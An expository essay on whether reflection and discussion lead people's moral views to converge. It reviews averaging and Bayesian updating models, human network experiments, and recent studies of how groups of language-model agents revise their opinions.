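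### Is one equilibrium necessary?

Freivogel's main reply to the critics is pluralism about justification, the view that several positions can each be justified for the people who hold them, given their starting commitments, the arguments they know and the weights they use. Not every position is justified, because most combinations of judgments don't fit together. The philosopher Michael DePaul likewise expected careful reflection to leave a small number of significantly different moral views.

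This is a good reply if the question is whether Anna is entitled to her view, but it is less helpful to someone who has to act on behalf of both Anna and Ben. If there are 22 justified views, and each sentence is true according to some of them and false according to others, knowing that all 22 are coherent doesn't settle any question. The fanatic's view is also coherent, so a pluralist who wants to exclude it needs another reason, such as that its starting judgments aren't credible.

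Perhaps people can keep different moral views and still accept the same rules for living together, as Rawls hoped. Lohse tested this in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* (2024), using an adapted version of Beisbart and colleagues' model. The adapted model has four general moral doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments and one political conception of justice. People start with some of the everyday judgments and reflect until they reach a fixed point.

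Across 70,000 simulations, covering many ways of connecting the doctrines to the political conception, people accepted the conception 34.7% of the time. They accepted it 74.5% of the time when all four doctrines implied it, and never when no doctrine was connected to it. The last result follows from the design, because people start with no political judgments, so only a moral doctrine could give them a reason to accept the conception. Lohse suggests adding political judgments to see whether people would then accept the conception on its own merits.

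Even 74.5% is well short of consensus. If ten people each independently had that chance of accepting the conception, all ten would accept it only about 5% of the time.

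## Do people revise opinions like averagers or like Bayesians?

Experimenters have tried to find out which update rule people follow, mostly by giving small groups a puzzle with a right answer. Averaging and Bayes' rule are hard to tell apart because they often produce the same opinions at first and differ only once people start hearing old information again.

### A network that separates the two rules

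Suppose an experimenter secretly chooses one of two bags. One holds five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other holds five blue and two yellow. Seven people each privately see one ball from the chosen bag. In every round, they all guess which bag it is and then see their neighbours' guesses. The network is three triangles joined at the corners. Anna, Ben and Chloe see each other's guesses, as do Chloe, Dan and Eve, and Eve, Faye and Gus.

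Since people can only name a colour, averaging becomes majority rule. Each person adopts the most common colour among their own and their neighbours' last guesses. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe see blue balls and the other four see yellow ones.

| Person | Guesses under majority rule | Guesses by Bayesians, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | Always blue | Blue, blue, blue, blue, yellow |
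| Chloe | Always blue | Blue, blue, blue, yellow, yellow |
| Dan | Always yellow | Yellow, yellow, blue, yellow, yellow |
| Eve, Faye and Gus | Always yellow | Always yellow |

Under majority rule, Chloe counts three blues and two yellows in every round, so she never changes her guess. If everyone is Bayesian and knows that the others are too, Eve can infer from Chloe's second guess that Anna and Ben both saw blue, because otherwise Chloe would have switched. Eve now knows the colour of all seven balls. When Eve still guesses yellow in round 3, Chloe can infer that Faye and Gus both saw yellow, so yellow leads four to three. Chloe switches, and Anna and Ben copy her one round later because Chloe sees everyone they see.

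Anna's later guesses provide a simpler test. Her first guess reveals her ball, and after that she can't tell Chloe anything new, because Chloe already sees everyone Anna sees. A Bayesian in Chloe's position would ignore Anna from then on, even if she suspected Anna of reasoning badly. But a majority follower would keep counting Anna's guess every round.

### Villagers in India and students in Mexico

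In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) gave this task to 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 undergraduates at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City. They placed people in groups of seven, showed them a diagram of the whole network, and let them look back at their neighbours' earlier guesses. Games lasted six rounds on average. In India, the participation fee plus the pay for a correct guess came to just under a day's wage.

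The networks contained clans, groups in which each member has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. Anna, Ben and Chloe are a clan. If everyone in a clan follows majority rule and they all make the same guess at any point, they never change it, even if it is wrong. The table shows how often participants departed from Bayesian behaviour in situations that distinguish the two rules.

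| What participants did | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| A clan kept a wrong guess that Bayesians would have given up | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Someone responded to a neighbour who could tell them nothing new | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| Someone who could have worked out which colour most people saw changed their guess anyway | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Someone failed to copy a neighbour who saw everyone they saw | 82.9% | 54.5% |

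Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated the mixture of Bayesians and majority followers that best explained all the guesses. The share of Bayesians was 10% in India and 50% in Mexico. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points, so the Mexican share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 86%. The gap between the two samples might reflect education, but the Indian villagers and Mexican students differed in many other ways too.

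The Bayesian standard in this experiment may also be too strict. It assumes that people never allow for others' mistakes, yet in round 2, where both rules lead to the same guess, about 13% of participants' guesses differed from it. If Eve might have made a mistake, Chloe shouldn't treat her guess as proof of what Faye and Gus saw. The researchers wanted to model Bayesians who allow for mistakes, but calculated that this would take a computer about 377 million years, even if everyone were Bayesian. No participant can have done that calculation, so those whose guesses matched a Bayesian's must have used some shortcut.

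Clans are common outside the laboratory. In simulations of majority rule on the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, with first guesses that were right 60% of the time, an average of 20–25% of households got stuck on the wrong answer. Getting stuck depends on people sharing only coarse opinions. If they shared exact probabilities and averaged them, small changes would keep passing between clans. This suggests that moral disagreement may last longer when people tell each other only whether something is wrong, not how sure they are.

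### Who gets too much influence?

Other experiments let people exchange numbers, so researchers can measure influence weights directly. *Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012) tested persuasion bias, the failure to allow for repetition, in groups of four. In the main network, Anna hears only Dan, Ben hears only Anna, Chloe hears Anna and Ben, and Dan hears Anna and Chloe. Each person starts with one number, and all four numbers are equally reliable, so Bayesians would end up weighting them equally. Plain averaging gives Anna the most influence, since everyone else hears her.

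Brandts, Giritligil and Weber later ran the same network with 76 students in Valencia and got a different result (*An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, 2015).

| Person | Bayesian weight | Weight under averaging | Corazzini and colleagues | Brandts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 25% | 42% | 27% | 46% |
| Ben | 25% | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| Chloe | 25% | 16% | 22% | 21% |
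| Dan | 25% | 32% | 31% | 29% |

Corazzini and colleagues concluded that people give extra weight to those who listen to many others, presumably because such people know more. Brandts and colleagues didn't need this idea to explain their results, which were close to plain averaging both here and in a network of their own. In their own network, averaging predicted weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%, and they measured 36%, 7%, 22% and 34%.

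Battiston and Stanca (2015), in *Boundedly Rational Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, designed a network to isolate how listening to others affects a member's weight. Two of its four members were each heard by two people, but one listened to two people and the other to one. Plain averaging would give both a weight of 32%. Among 96 students in Milan, the member who listened to more people had a weight of 29% and the other 22%, which supports Corazzini and colleagues.

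The conflict may come from differences in the tasks. Corazzini and colleagues asked people to work out the average of the four starting numbers, as did Battiston and Stanca, who also told participants to average every number they knew or could infer. Brandts and colleagues asked people to estimate an unknown quantity from noisy clues. In the first two experiments, the weights are closer to equal than to the averaging prediction, although statistical tests reject exact equality in both. So people may keep track of sources fairly well when the task makes it obvious that they should, but stop doing so when they are trying to estimate something unknown. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

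People benefit from hearing more opinions when those opinions are independent, but they handle shared sources badly. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), 1,040 online participants guessed in sequence after seeing some of the earlier guesses. Seeing more earlier guesses improved accuracy when those guesses didn't share sources.

### Larger groups fit neither rule

Choi, Gale and Kariv, who ran the first experiments of this kind in 2005, found that Bayes' rule described people well. But their groups had only three members, so there was little repeated information to keep track of, and their model allowed for people making mistakes and expecting others to make them.

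Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, used groups of seven and varied how much people knew about the network. Participants behaved differently when they could see the whole network, which averagers should not do. Averaging still matched more individual guesses than Bayes' rule did. When groups reached consensus, each rule predicted the consensus correctly only about 25–30% of the time. Participants seemed to discount overlapping information crudely, by relying more on their own evidence when their neighbours were also linked to each other.

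Mueller-Frank and Neri ran similar experiments with groups of five or seven, in which people knew only who their neighbours were. They proposed a compromise called quasi-Bayesian updating, which keeps some features of Bayesian reasoning without requiring people to work out everything a guess implies. Even when everyone in a group of five could see everyone else's guesses, only 70% of groups ended with all five people giving the right answer.

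Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, studied groups of 18 people, each given a private clue that was right 70% of the time. In one of their seven networks, everybody was linked to everybody. Averaging and Bayesian updating both predict that all 18 people in this network will be right from the second round on, unless the clues are tied, but participants fell short of this.

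Agranov and colleagues found two reasons:

- People clung to their own first guess when most of their neighbours disagreed, though less so when the majority against them was larger.
- People too rarely copied a neighbour who was better informed than they were. This was partly because they could see that the neighbour was clinging to a first guess too, but they copied even less than that would justify.

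The researchers then changed the network in which a single "gatekeeper" saw everyone else's guesses, giving the gatekeeper no private clue and telling everyone so. This removed more than 70% of the mistakes that gatekeepers had made when their own clue put them in the minority, and the others became more willing to copy the gatekeeper. The group did better even though it had less information, because the gatekeeper had no guess of their own to defend.

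Agranov and colleagues report that simply adding extra weight on oneself to the averaging rule doesn't fit their data, even though clinging to a first guess looks like the attachment in Friedkin and Johnsen's model. They report that a mixture of averagers and Bayesians like the one estimated for India and Mexico doesn't fit either. They suggest that people may find it hard to switch, and that the difficulty depends on how strong the opposing evidence is.

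Group size explains part of the conflict between these experiments. Bayes' rule fit best in groups of three, while averaging fit much better in a 2023 experiment with networks of 40 people. But people in the 18-person groups changed their opinions less than either rule predicts, so we can't conclude that large groups simply average.

### Discussions without a right answer

Guessing the colour of a bag is very different from deciding what one owes to strangers, and the kind of question matters even when there is a right answer. In *Belief diffusion in social networks*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2015) let people revise their answers after seeing their neighbours' answers. How the answers changed depended strongly on whether the question was one of logic or of fact.

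Friedkin and Johnsen tested their own model on questions closer to values. They had groups of two to four students discuss dilemmas about risk, such as what chance of success a dangerous operation must have before one should advise a patient to have it. Students recorded an opinion in private, talked, recorded a final opinion, and divided a set of chips to show how much each person had influenced them. The model predicted final opinions well from the first opinions and the chips.

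The students allocated the chips after the discussion, when they already knew whose view they had moved towards, which weakens this support. The experiment therefore shows that people's accounts of who influenced them fit their final opinions, but it can't show that anyone could have forecast those opinions beforehand.

Discussing such dilemmas also often makes a group's average opinion more extreme, which psychologists call group polarization. Averaging can produce this shift if people with extreme views have more influence, but only within the range of the starting opinions.

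Joaquin Navajas and co-authors studied moral disagreement in *Reaching consensus in polarized moral debates* (2019). More than 3,000 people at live events in two countries rated how acceptable a controversial action was in several moral scenarios. They then formed groups of three and tried to agree on a common rating. Groups that succeeded often included a confident moderate alongside people who held extreme views with low confidence. The confident moderates had the most influence on the group's rating.

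That result fits averaging weighted by confidence. On a factual question, giving confident people more weight makes sense if they are more often right, which an experimenter can check. Nobody can run that check on a moral scenario. A confident moderate may have thought hard about both sides, or may just be a good mediator. A shared rating can also be just a compromise, so it is weak evidence that anyone's values changed.

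### Does influence fall with distance?

In bounded confidence models, people ignore opinions too far from their own. *Polarization on Social Media* (2024) tested this assumption with people recruited on Facebook. It measured their opinions before and after they read arguments that came from different ideological positions and appealed to different moral concerns. People generally moved towards the view they had read, and moved more if they saw its source as ideologically similar to themselves. The study found weak evidence that people moved away from a view, and only when the disagreement was very large.

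So influence seems to weaken with distance, but this doesn't establish a confidence bound. Suppose Anna moves 30% of the way towards an opinion 10 points from hers and 10% of the way towards one 50 points away. The distant opinion moves her by a smaller share of the gap but by more points, 5 instead of 3. Camps last only if influence is exactly zero beyond some distance, and an experiment that exposes people to one argument can hardly distinguish zero influence from very weak influence. Few earlier studies have tested whether influence weakens with distance, and their results are mixed.

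The evidence is more useful for judging whether contact between camps does harm. When the researchers put their estimates into a simulation of social media, showing people more distant opinions reduced polarization. If people had moved away from opponents more readily, the same change could have increased it.

### What a few rounds can't show

Experiments on updating usually last an hour or two, and in that time two rules with opposite long-run outcomes can look the same. Suppose Anna and Ben start at 0 and 10 on a survey scale, and each gives the other 5% of their trust. Chloe and Dan also start at 0 and 10, but each gives the other 5.6% of their trust and has a susceptibility of 0.9, which means they stay slightly attached to their first opinions.

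| Rounds | Gap between Anna and Ben | Gap between Chloe and Dan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| In the long run | 0 | 5 |

If they answered in whole numbers, both pairs would report 1 and 9 after three rounds, even though Anna and Ben will eventually agree and Chloe and Dan will stay 5 points apart. More participants wouldn't help much with a scale that coarse.

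Real experiments have a similar problem. In the experiment by Brandts and colleagues, opinions in most groups moved closer together over 16 rounds, but no group ended with all four estimates identical. The groups may have needed more time, or they might never have agreed.

Most of these experiments also rule out things people would do in a serious moral discussion. Participants exchange a colour or a number, and can't say where it came from or give reasons for it. If Anna could tell Chloe "I'm only repeating what you told me", much of the double counting would disappear. The networks and starting evidence are fixed too, so people can't look for new evidence or ask anyone else.

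A person who reflects for years might also change the rule they use to revise their opinions. Brandts and colleagues had each group play four games with new numbers, and this practice didn't stop the double counting. But someone with decades to think could read about persuasion bias, notice it in their own reasoning and start asking people for their sources. They might instead become more attached to their views with age. A short laboratory experiment gives little indication of which is more likely.

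## Do groups of language models follow these rules?

Anyone who wanted to simulate centuries of moral deliberation would probably use language models as the deliberators. The way each model revises its opinions would help determine where the deliberation ended. In 2026, several research groups tested whether language models follow the classical rules by having copies of a model discuss a question and recording each copy's opinion after every round.

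### Good fits on questions with right answers

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, fitted Friedkin and Johnsen's model to groups of language models. In that model, agents average what they hear but keep giving some weight to their first opinions. Groups of four to eight agents spent ten rounds on multiple-choice questions about common sense or which software tool suits a task. The six language models tested included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. Depending on the language model, the fitted rule accounted for 85–98% of the variation in the probabilities that agents gave to the answers. When fitted only up to round 7, it predicted 77–97% of the variation in the last three rounds.

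Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, also found a close fit. They used GPT-5.4 mini and two Qwen2.5 models, with five agents, five rounds and three sets of questions with right answers. But the best-fitting weights changed from question to question, and agents more confident than the rest tended to have the most influence. So the rule describes a discussion well afterwards, but forecasting a discussion of a new question would require knowing its weights in advance. The agents also reached consensus more often than the rule would suggest, since attachment normally keeps opinions apart.

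*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) finds that DeepSeek V3 agents follow plain averaging almost perfectly, while the fit is worst for Mistral Large agents.

### Opinions that leave the starting range

Under both plain averaging and averaging with attachment, every opinion stays within the range of the group's first opinions. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that language models' opinions often leave that range. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and then revised their answers over five rounds, each seeing one other agent's previous answer. In one run, all three agents initially gave the correct diagnosis, COVID, a probability of about 0.60, but the probability rose to 0.93.

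Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, an opinion that keeps pulling an agent regardless of what the others say. In each round, the agent moves part of the way towards its neighbour and part of the way towards its anchor. Suppose Anna starts at 0.5 and Ben at 0.6, both have an anchor of 0.9, and each moves 30% of the way towards the other and 30% of the way towards the anchor. After one round they are at 0.65 and 0.66, both above where either began, and over further rounds they approach 0.9. If each agent's anchor is its own first opinion, the model becomes Friedkin and Johnsen's.

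The table compares the two rules on runs that Pokharel and Dantu had not used for fitting. A score of 1 means a rule predicts every change of opinion perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average change.

| Model | Runs that left the starting range by more than 0.10 | Score of Friedkin and Johnsen's rule | Score with hidden anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 0.04 | 0.44 |
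| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.12 | −0.94 |

Hidden anchors therefore clearly help only with Llama, as Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge. They also inferred the anchors from the opinions and did not look for them inside the models. Llama's groups moved the most but reached the right diagnosis least often, in 43% of runs compared with 57% for each of the other models, so the anchor isn't simply the correct diagnosis.

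### Contested topics

On questions without an agreed answer, a group's final opinion seems to depend more on the model and the topic than on the agents' starting opinions. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as euthanasia, veganism and bitcoin for 80 rounds. They prompted each agent with a side to start on and how much weight to give its own view. The agents usually came close to consensus, but plain averaging correctly predicted whether they would end up for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, about as often as guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could still end up against it, while groups discussing veganism leaned in favour of veganism.

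In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) fitted eight rules to discussions among 30 copies of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 to find out which parts of the classical models matter. The discussions covered climate change, vaccines and gun control. Adding a pull towards one fixed opinion, the same for every copy, cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. Adding attachment to first opinions barely reduced the error, although the prompts kept reminding each copy of its assigned stance. Giving more weight to like-minded neighbours, a gradual version of bounded confidence, changed the error by a few per cent at most.

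The fitted weights imply that the starting point hardly matters. For Llama on gun control, groups with starting averages of −0.5 and 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, would end at about 0.69 and 0.81. For Qwen3 on the same topic, the fitted weight on first opinions was zero. This is Hegselmann and Krause's truth-attraction model with the model's own leaning in place of the truth. (Probine and colleagues caution that the pull may partly reflect their prompts and their way of scoring opinions.)

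Runs of such a simulation from many different starting points would all lead to much the same view. People could easily mistake this start-independence for a sign that reflection had found the answer.

### Does the network matter?

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) respond to a single message. The topics were 45 factual claims, a third true, a third false (such as that goldfish have a three-second memory) and a third uncertain. Across 73,080 trials, 22–68% of a model's new opinions fell outside the range between its previous opinion and the one it heard. Much of this was drift, since the models also changed their answers when they heard nothing. Without the cases that drift could explain, the figure was 4–13% for seven of the models and 38% for the smallest. Between 5% and 24% of responses moved away from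 the opinion the model heard, though drift may explain some of these too.

Dhayalkar then placed 12 real agents in four kinds of network for eight rounds. Changing the network moved their final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In simulations of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds, based on the measured responses, the network's connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the final average opinion.

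This last result departs from classical theory less than the paper's title suggests. Under plain averaging, connectivity also mainly affects how fast a group agrees, and the average opinion barely moves if influence is fairly even. Yazici and colleagues tested speed directly and found that disagreement halved about as quickly as the network's second-largest eigenvalue predicts. Together, the two studies suggest that the network affects how fast these groups agree and the language model largely determines what they agree on.

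The main departure from these rules is that first opinions lose their influence. With the two smallest models, simulated groups that started at an average opinion of 0.3 ended in the same place as groups that started at 0.7. Committed agents also had less effect than they would under averaging. Dhayalkar fixed up to 10% of the agents at 0.95, which moved the final average by at most 0.15. If the other agents had moved halfway towards a randomly chosen neighbour in each round, they would have covered almost four-fifths of the distance to 0.95.

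### Tasks, measures or models?

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from what they measured. Abedini and colleagues scored how well the rule predicted opinions, while Pokharel and Dantu scored how well it predicted changes of opinion, which is much harder. Suppose opinions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and typically move by 0.05 per round. Predicting that nobody changes their mind would account for 97% of the variation in the next round's opinions but none of the variation in the changes. Friedkin and Johnsen's rule scored about 0.95 for gpt-oss-120b on the first measure and 0.37 for the smaller gpt-oss-20b on the second, even on the runs used for fitting.

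Predicting the end of a discussion from its beginning is also easier than predicting a new discussion, particularly if opinions have mostly settled by round 7. Each group in Abedini and colleagues' study included an agent instructed to defend a wrong answer. When one agent is sure of a wrong answer and others are fairly sure of the right one, the starting opinions cover such a wide range that later opinions have little room to fall outside it.

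The results also depend on the model. Llama 3.1 left the starting range far more often than the other two models on the same diagnosis task, and it also gave the least weight to its neighbours in Probine and colleagues' study.

The kind of task probably matters because it affects where a model's first opinion comes from, rather than because some tasks have a right answer. When a model answers a quiz question, its first opinion is usually its own, so attachment to that opinion is nearly the same as a pull towards the model's view. On contested topics, the researchers assigned the first opinions, so attachment to them was distinct from a pull towards the model's own view. The Llama runs on diagnosis don't fit this explanation, because those agents chose their own first answers and still moved far from them. A simulation of Anna's reflection would resemble the contested-topic experiments, since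 the model would start from her values and not its own.

### Many copies of one model

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more copies improves their average judgment only up to a point. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average of N copies has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/N times that of one copy. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of a million copies is about as accurate as the average of two copies with independent errors. Correlated errors can also mislead a whole group. In Dhayalkar's simulations, groups of Qwen2.5-7B ended up believing the false claims in 83% of runs, because small shifts towards belief added up. Groups of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B rejected them, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer.

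Copies can also become more alike as they talk, which researchers call homogenisation. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from what the same copies do alone. The researchers gave 25 agents different jobs and opinions, with equal numbers on each side, and had them discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration or left- and right-wing politics for ten rounds. The agents ran on Llama, Mistral or Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a matching solo run, each agent saw only its own previous replies.

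The variance in the solo agents' opinions fell by 44% on average, although nobody was influencing them. Nearly all of this drop came between the first and second rounds. Part of it may be due to the prompts, since only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their position. In groups, the variance fell by 70–86%, depending on the network, and ended lower than among the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs.

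In 53 runs, every agent that still had a view ended on the same side, and in 21 of these all 25 agents ended with the same extreme position. Compromise by plain averaging would have taken the groups close to neutral, because the two sides started out balanced.

### Can designers keep the agents apart?

Fadel and colleagues tested three ways of prompting agents to keep their differences. The most effective one hid who had made each argument, grouped the arguments by side and asked the agent for its opinion twice, with the sides in a different order each time. The agent's opinion changed only if both answers moved the same way. The method also brought back arguments for a side that had nearly disappeared and confronted agents whose opinions had settled with a devil's advocate.

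Groups using this method kept twice as much variance as ordinary groups, and none reached complete consensus. But like the other two methods, it mostly delayed the loss. Variance took about four rounds to halve instead of three, and it still halved in 91 of 108 runs. Keeping more variance isn't necessarily an improvement, because the agents may have become less responsive to good arguments. A simpler precaution, which Fadel and colleagues also recommend, is to collect every agent's judgment before any of them talk, though this can't remove biases that the copies already share.

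Using different models should help somewhat, but their errors overlap too. In a comparison of more than 350 models that Fadel and colleagues cite, the models, especially the more accurate ones, gave the same wrong answers far more often than they would by chance.

A mixed group may also just follow whichever model changes its answers least. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models judge who was to blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, over up to four rounds. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six dilemmas and Gemini in 412. When models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 was one of the two that conformed most. So even the choice of which model answers first could affect the moral view a simulated discussion reaches.

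Designers could instead set the update rule themselves. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, stored each agent's opinion as a probability outside the model. The model put this opinion into words, a second step turned the words back into a number, and a fixed formula updated the listeners' opinions. They ran 20 agents for 20 rounds on an invented policy question, so that the models would have no strong views of their own. When some agents were stubborn, final opinions closely matched Friedkin and Johnsen's predictions.

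When no agent was stubborn, the agents reached agreement, as plain averaging predicts, but often at a different value from the one it predicts. Starting from an average of 0.50, groups using GPT-5.4 ended at 0.50, GPT-5.4 mini at 0.44, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.15 and Llama 4 Scout at 0.01. Each model slightly distorted opinions when putting them into words or reading them back, and where the distortions were mostly in the same direction, they accumulated over the rounds.

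## Which assumptions hold for values, and what follows for extrapolating them?

The results on agreement rest on eight assumptions that may fail when the opinions are values. No single model needs all of them.

| Assumption | What relies on it | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The question and scale stay fixed | Nearly every result | New disagreements appear as fast as old ones fade |
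| Trust weights stay fixed | Influence weights, and disagreement along one dimension | The consensus depends on who trusted whom first |
| Chains of influence link everyone | Consensus under averaging | Separate groups settle at separate points |
| People share a prior | Aumann's theorem | People know each other's opinions and still disagree |
| People agree on what the evidence shows | Agreement among Bayesians who see the same evidence | Unlimited evidence leaves them apart |
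| A truth attracts everyone | The Funnel theorem | Some people never reach it |
| People reason independently | The accuracy of large groups | Shared errors remain, however many people join |
| Nobody can rewrite the update rule | Nearly every result | People stop listening before they agree |

### Questions and scales that change

Some moral questions stay fixed. People can argue for a century about whether torture is ever permissible without changing what they are asking. But reflection also raises new questions, and existing agreement may not extend to them. In an essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill compare two theories of what makes a life go well, one that counts only pleasure and one that counts only satisfied preferences. Good health now matters under both, because it helps people feel pleasure and get what they want. With far better technology, the best life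 under the first theory might be a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, and that life would have little value under the second.

New questions can keep people apart even if they move closer on every old one. Suppose Anna and Ben halve their disagreement on each open question every year, but a new question comes up each year on which they start one point apart. Their total disagreement, counted just after a new question comes up, settles at two points. If their disagreements shrink by only 2% a year, the total settles at 50 points.

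People may also replace the concepts they started with. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two extremes. At one, very similar values might end up far apart, because how each person reformulates them depends on small details. At the other, very different values might turn out to concern the same underlying thing. For example, Anna might care about dignity and Ben about autonomy until they notice that both mainly want people to be able to refuse.

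Finer questions can also make conflicts easier to settle. Standard decision theory takes a person's options and outcomes as given, while *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models people who refine both their options and their values. It proves that refinement that isn't too burdensome benefits a rational agent in expectation, and that it can turn a zero-sum conflict into one where both sides can gain. Two people who fight over an orange may discover that one wants the juice and the other the peel, so both can be satisfied even though they still want different things.

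The consensus also depends on the scale used to measure opinions. The three friends who would give away 2%, 10% and 30% of their income reached 14% by averaging percentages. If they treated the step from 2% to 4% as equal to the step from 15% to 30%, averaging with equal weights would take them to 8.4%. Both scales make sense for income. There is no natural unit for how wrong a lie is, so a modeller has to pick one.

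### Trust and contact

Reflection changes whom people trust. People can still reach consensus if everyone always gives everyone else at least some minimum share of trust, but the position they agree on then depends on the order of events. Suppose Anna's opinion starts at 0 and Ben's at 1. If Anna moves halfway to Ben, Ben then moves halfway to her, and they finally split the difference, they agree on 0.625. If Ben moves first, they agree on 0.375.

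A more serious problem is how people decide whom to trust on moral questions. Anna has no record of moral truths to check Ben's views against, so she may judge his moral sense partly by whether he agrees with her. Trust then falls as opinions get further apart, as in the bounded confidence models, and lasting camps become possible again.

The assumption that everyone can influence everyone else looks easier to satisfy. Few societies are now completely isolated, and whoever runs a simulation can connect everyone in it. But people influence each other through pressure as well as reasons. Forethought mentions the Mormon Church, which had long endorsed polygamy when the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. An averaging model would represent this change in the same way as persuasion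 by argument.

Some of those affected can't influence anyone's opinion. Forethought observes that past moral progress often came when wronged groups spoke up for themselves, which the roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter every day can't do. Future people can't speak up either, and designers could make digital minds that never complain. In an averaging model, anyone whose opinion nobody hears has an influence weight of zero, so their interests count only as much as others care about them.

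### Priors, and intuitions as evidence

The best argument for a common prior is that people have no good reason to favour their own priors. Aaronson asks how Anna could justify preferring her prior when, for all she knows, someone switched it with another person's at birth. A common prior would also include shared probabilities for every way of weighing evidence, so it would settle more than it first appears to.

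This argument implies that people should share a prior, but not which one. A designer could choose one for them, but the choice affects where they end up whenever the evidence doesn't settle the question. Suppose Anna starts at 10% on a moral claim, Ben starts at 90%, and the available arguments multiply each person's odds by three. Anna ends at 25% and Ben at 96%. If the designer starts both of them at 50%, they agree on 75%, but that figure depends on the designer's choice of prior.

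People would also have to agree on what counts as evidence. In ethics the main candidate is intuition, and it is hard to see how philosophers could start without it. The usual objection is that evolution and upbringing would have given us many of our intuitions whether or not they were true. If people would feel that their own children come first even if that were false, the feeling shouldn't change anyone's odds that it is true. Anna may think that a false claim would have been much less likely to feel right, and Ben may disagree. As with the reports on the charity, more intuitions of the same kind won't settle that dispute.

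Extrapolation avoids part of this problem. Anna's feeling about her children is certainly evidence of what she would value after reflection, whether or not it is evidence of a moral truth. Someone predicting those values can therefore use her intuitions without deciding whether they are reliable. The problem returns if Anna would reject an intuition after learning where it came from, because the prediction then depends on how she would answer the question that she and Ben couldn't settle.

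### Would people let the truth pull them?

Even a small pull towards the truth brings everyone to it if everyone keeps feeling that pull. Forethought says that some feature of the world itself would have to create such a pull. Perhaps the arguments for the correct moral view are much stronger than those for any other, or perhaps having a good experience inclines anyone to believe that it is good.

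But people can avoid a pull they don't like. If there is a correct moral view, Forethought expects most people to find it strange or even alien. On one theory of moral judgment, believing an act is wrong automatically gives people some motive not to do it. People who suspect that the truth would require sacrifices might then prefer not to learn it, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. In the model, these people would reduce their own pull to zero, and the Funnel theorem would no longer apply. On the rival theory, people can believe an act is wrong and not care. The theorem could then hold for their beliefs even if their behavior didn't change.

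Over the last few centuries, many societies have moved towards democracy and equal rights, which gives some support to the idea of a pull. But Forethought lists other possible causes, such as a wave of liberal ideas that could easily have gone differently, the economic needs of industrial societies, and the advantages of fitting in with trading partners. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* likewise concludes that a general trend towards agreement isn't enough to defend moral realism. The trend also may not be general. Forethought cites a 2024 study by Jackson and Medvedev, which it hadn't vetted, in which Western values moved away from those of the rest of the world over 40 years.

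### Separate minds and changing rules

People from distant cultures come closest to being independent moral reasoners, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between neighbours, though it is weaker if they have talked to each other. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen had language models debate each other, models that reached the same verdict also came to cite more similar values. So two people who give the same reason for the same conclusion may have picked up both from one conversation.

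The last assumption in the table is that the way each person changes their mind stays the same over time. This is reasonable for an afternoon's discussion, and for longer periods if people's habits of thought are stable. But small changes in openness can determine whether people ever agree. Suppose Ben never moves and Anna moves halfway towards him in the first year.

- If she halves her openness every year, she moves a quarter of the remaining way in the second year, an eighth in the third, and so on. She listens to Ben every year but never closes the last 29% of the gap.
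- If she moves a third of the remaining way in the second year, a quarter in the third, and so on, the gap is down to 9% after ten years and eventually disappears.

After three years, the gaps are 33% and 25%, so an observer would hardly guess that the two outcomes will be so different.

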